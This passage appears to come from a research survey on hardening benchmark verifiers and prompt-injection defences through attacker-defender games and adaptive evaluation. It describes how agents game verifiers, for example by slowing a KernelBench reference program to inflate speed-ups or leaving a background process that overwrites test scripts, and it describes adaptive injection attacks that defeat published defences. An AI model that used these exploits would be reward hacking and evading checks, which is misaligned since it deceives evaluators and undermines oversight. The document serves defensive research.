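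Comparing several sources offers some protection. According to *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), security agents became more likely to reject a false claim when they also retrieved independent evidence. This protection failed when false material dominated the results, which an attacker could bring about by publishing several reports that agree. The number of contributors who support a rule in a defence pool is therefore weak evidence for it unless they are known to be independent.

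*CAITLYN* (2026) describes a more cautious way to share defences against injection. Sharing is off by default, a person audits every contribution before release, and imported rules never activate automatically. A convincing false rule could still get past the auditor, and anyone who stole an operator's credentials could bypass the process. Sharing the guard itself adds a different risk. *From Shield to Target* (2026) explains that one document designed to make a guard reason at great length can slow down every agent that shares that guard.

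### Conditions for sharing

Sharing defences most clearly helps when targets run the same code, because a fix to that code then works the same way on each target. A developer can test whether sharing would help by running one successful attack against several targets and applying the same fix to each. If the fix stops the attack only on the original target, the others probably need their own games. Flaws also have to recur often enough to justify the extra checking. When targets have only a few components in common, such as Terminal Bench's standard scripts, the developer can share defences for those components alone.

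Each target's defender should also test a fix before importing it, using legitimate work typical of that target's users. KernelBench's reference solution was too narrow for this. A pool could store honest solutions that earlier fixes had wrongly rejected, and every new fix would have to accept them. The defender that narrowed the over-strict KernelBench fix could then have added the wrongly rejected submission to the pool, so that later fixes would not reject it again.

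Rejections are worth sharing too. In Zhong and colleagues' loop, a task that rejects an imported patch discards it only for itself. One confirmed rejection could instead remove the patch from the whole pool. If each of 100 targets had an independent 5% chance of detecting a harmful patch, the patch would escape them all only 0.6% of the time. That independence requires the targets to test different kinds of legitimate use.

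## How strong and well informed must the attacker be?

A game fixes only the flaws its attacker finds, so a weak attacker can end it too early. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues' loop ended after two rounds when run without a shared pool or access to the verifier's code. Its attacker, Gemini 3 Flash, found no further exploits, but the verifier was no harder for Claude Opus 4.7 to break than before. A stronger attacker would help, but the strongest models a benchmark will face may not exist yet when its developers harden it. Zhong and colleagues therefore give a weaker attacker more information than later models should have.

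### Letting the attacker read the tests

An agent taking a benchmark normally sees the task's instructions and its own working environment, but not the test scripts. Zhong and colleagues call an attacker in this position blind. The attacker in their loop also gets a read-only copy of the test scripts and of the files that build the environment, so it can target particular checks. They instruct it to ignore exploits it would have almost no chance of finding without the source, such as overwriting a particular internal variable by name. Blocking those would make the verifier stricter without stopping a realistic attack.

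A timing exploit shows what this access adds. KernelBench calculates the speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. An attacker can therefore inflate it by slowing the reference down, which is less obvious than making the submission look faster but works equally well. On a three-dimensional average pooling task, an informed attacker noticed this and made the reference do useless calculations before each timed run. The verifier reported a speed-up of 93,862 times.

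Informed attackers used this exploit twice during the loop, but none of 49 blind attempts on the same task did. A blind attacker could in principle have worked it out from the definition of a speed-up, and zero in 49 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% per attempt. Access is most useful for flaws like this, which a blind attacker will rarely find but might find eventually.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* measures how the attacker's access affects hardening, using 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Before the game starts, this newer version of the loop moves the verifier into a separate container, where the agent cannot tamper with it directly. That step alone cut the per-attempt success rate of Claude Opus 5, attacking blind, from 69.9% to 30.1%. The game then lowered the rate to 25.8% when its own attacker was blind, and to 12.1% when that attacker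 could read the verifier.

More rounds did not make up for a blind attacker's lack of information. With a blind attacker in the loop, Claude's success rate was 26.8% after two rounds and 25.8% after fifteen. With an informed attacker, it fell from 18.3% to 12.1% over the same rounds. Informing the attacker raised the estimated cost per task from $0.54 to $1.45, and the final verifier accepted 91.2% of honest attempts, compared with 93.8% when the attacker was blind.

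An informed attacker could also use up rounds on attacks that no blind agent would make. Zhong and colleagues recommend withdrawing the attacker's access after the eighth of ten rounds, so that the last two test the verifier against a blind attacker, which is the realistic threat. These rounds are weak evidence that the verifier resists that threat, though the paper says they certify it. The attacker is still Gemini 3 Flash, and the loop ends after three failed attempts in one round. If the attacker finds a particular exploit in one attempt out of five, it will miss that exploit in all three attempts about half the time.

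### Can a weaker model protect against a stronger one?

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as both attacker and defender, then tested the hardened verifiers with stronger models as blind attackers.

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacker | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacker's own ideas | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, attacker's own ideas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 0% |
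| Terminal Bench, attacker's own ideas | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, known human-designed exploits | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 39% |

A weaker model can therefore build defences that stop many attacks by a stronger one, even one from another developer. The defences did much less against eight exploits designed by people, which Zhong and colleagues took from public reports. The most successful exploit leaves behind a background process that waits for the test script and overwrites it. Its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%. An attacker that tried all eight exploits could still break 71 of the 77 hardened tasks.

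Zhong and colleagues think human-designed exploits require creative leaps that current agents miss. They are less worried about this gap when the agent taking the benchmark is from the same generation as the attacker in the loop, because similar models tend to find similar attacks. That is reasonable for attacks a model has to invent, but these eight exploits are public, so a later model might learn them from its training data.

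The follow-up gave its defences a harder test by also letting the stronger model read the verifier. Two smaller models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, did the hardening. The table gives Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt, except in the last column.

| Benchmark | Blind: before → after | Reads the verifier: before → after | Tasks broken at least once in three informed attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
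| Terminal Bench | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 71.6% |
| SETA | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 86.5% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 88.7% |

Much of the protection depends on the stronger attacker knowing less than the weaker one did. On KernelBench, Claude never succeeded blind but succeeded in four-fifths of its attempts when it could read the verifier. (Separating the verifier had already cut the blind rate there to 3.1%, so the game had little left to do against blind attacks.)

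The blind figures therefore apply only while the verifier stays secret, which is hard to ensure. KernelBench's original timing code is on a public website, where an agent with internet access could read it. Security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works, and *The Attacker Moves Second* argues for the same assumption when testing defences for language models.

### Attackers who can respond to the defence

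On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues tested every version of the verifier against the same set of attacks. This is fair for an attacker that sees neither the verifier nor its verdict, because it would have submitted the same code to any version. It also keeps random differences between attacks out of the comparison. But it cannot show what an attacker would do after learning that its first idea had failed, as a model in reinforcement learning would from its rewards. The 0% result is therefore better evidence about a single evaluation than about months of training against the same verifier.

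An adaptive test lets the attacker see how the defended system responds and revise the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection this way. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Two of the defences add markers or reminders to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, switching to adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did better than the other filters but still let through 71% of adaptive attacks.

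One of the broken defences came from an attacker-defender game. Data Sentinel trained a detector with a min-max objective and reported that it missed almost no attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning got past the detector in every case, and could redirect the model about as well as with no defence. Training against one opponent evidently gives little protection against a later one that searches much harder.

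Attackers also succeeded more often when they knew how the defence worked. The MELON defence runs the model a second time with a different instruction and looks for actions that appear in both runs. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about this procedure and 95% when it knew the details.

The researchers chose an attack suited to each defence and allowed plenty of computing power, so these rates do not predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Even so, their automated attacks were not the strongest available. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the more than 500 participants in a human red-teaming contest collectively succeeded in all of them. Together, the participants brought far more variety to their attacks than any single attacker would.

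Two 2026 papers show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. Le and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 cut the success rate of stored HarmBench jailbreaks from 25.6% to 8.2%, but cut the adaptive program AutoDAN-Turbo's only from 98.0% to 97.9%. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues replayed injections collected from real websites against seven browsing agents, and the injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts, revising the injection based on the agent's responses, the rates rose to between 31% and 95%.

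The gap is sometimes smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averages the success rate of the most successful attack on each of several defences for a small Qwen model. The average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones.

Some defences do hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result may not extend to jailbreaks, because a known secret is presumably easier for a program to recognise than harmful advice.

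### How the attacker's strength changes the result

A defence can look perfect because the test attacker is too weak. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 100 scenarios. In one, an agent books a tutoring session, and the attacker hides text in the booking system's reply to make the agent record health measurements. The attackers' goals are harmless by design, so the target has to stick to the user's task and cannot pass by recognising that an action is dangerous.

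Sixteen copies of the attacking model work in eight teams, share notes and see each other's best attempts. Together they can make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
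|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

A developer who tested Argon using only the older Gemini models as attackers would have recorded no failures in 100 scenarios. When Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 of those scenarios in 150 attempts and in 34 with the full budget. The researchers switched off the separate filters that normally protect the models, so these figures are for the models alone.

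In the same experiments, better information partly made up for an attacker's weakness. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could read Argon's private reasoning, it succeeded in 8% of scenarios instead of none. Experience from earlier scenarios helped more. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, it succeeded in 9% of scenarios if it started each one without a list of proven strategies, and in 39% if it could build up such a list during the test. Against the same target, Argon succeeded in 65% of scenarios without a list, so experience closed about half the gap between the weaker attacker and the stronger one. Argon's success rate rose to 95% when it could also learn from experience.

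An attacker that never succeeds may be unable to learn. *RAISED* (2026) describes an attempt to train an adaptive attacker against several defended models. In most cases every attack earned a reward of zero, and the paper rightly does not count those runs as evidence of security.

### From one attempt to many

Even a low success rate per attempt can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

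$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts all fail with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the defender would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some targets are much easier to break than others. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time on average across 100 targets. Making 100 attempts on each target will break about 63 of them if every target has the same 1% weakness, but only one if a single target always breaks and the other 99 never do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore gives each harmful request its own success probability $p_i$. The expected share of requests broken after $N$ attempts is the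 average of $1-(1-p_i)^N$ over all requests.

Published results fall between these extremes. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives a 17.8% success rate for a single prompt injection when the model operates a computer's graphical interface without safeguards. The rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate would have passed 98% by the 20th. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so a single success rate for the model would have been misleading.

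The formula also helps to separate the effect of revising injections from that of repeating them. In Chen and colleagues' test, the original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks. Repeating them unchanged 64 times could have broken at most about 27% of tasks, the figure if all tasks were equally vulnerable. The adaptive attacker broke 65%, so its revisions must have helped. For Claude Sonnet 5, the original injections succeeded on 2.05% of tasks, which puts the same limit at 73%. The adaptive attacker broke only 31%, so the rates alone do not show that its revisions helped.

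*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. This shows whether an attack is reliable, but a defender usually needs to know whether any attempt will succeed, because a single success can leak a password.

### What a sound test requires

A test should use attack families that were not used in the game, as Qi and colleagues did when testing their guard model. Holding out individual prompts is not enough, because a defence can learn to recognise one way of disguising requests and then appear to generalise when a new request is disguised the same way.

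The attacker used for testing should also be stronger than the one used in the game and know how the defence works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out this kind of test for systems that check an agent's actions. The attacker knows the checker's rules and can try to forge the labels that mark information as trustworthy, or to persuade the user to approve a harmful action. The test also measures how much useful work the agent still completes and how often the system asks the user for approval. When secrecy is part of the defence, as it is for benchmark verifiers, testing with both blind and informed attackers shows how much the defence depends on the secret.

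The attacker then needs to see the result of each attempt and try again, as the attackers in FORK and GPT‑Red's training do. Before the main test, the developer should confirm that this attacker can beat the undefended system. Otherwise, repeated failures may only mean that the attacker is broken. People should also attack the system, because they often succeeded where automated search failed.

The results should include the benign pass rate, the success rate per attempt, and the share of targets broken after several attempt counts, such as 1, 10 and 100. In the follow-up's blind test on Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attempts and broke 17.6% of tasks within three attempts. If the tasks had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, it would have broken about 32%. The remaining flaws were therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, so the developer can focus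 the next rounds on those tasks.

A developer needs many test attacks to support a claim of near-perfect security. If an attack fails about 300 independent times in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. This limit applies only to the attacker tested, so the developer has to repeat the test when a stronger attacking model appears.
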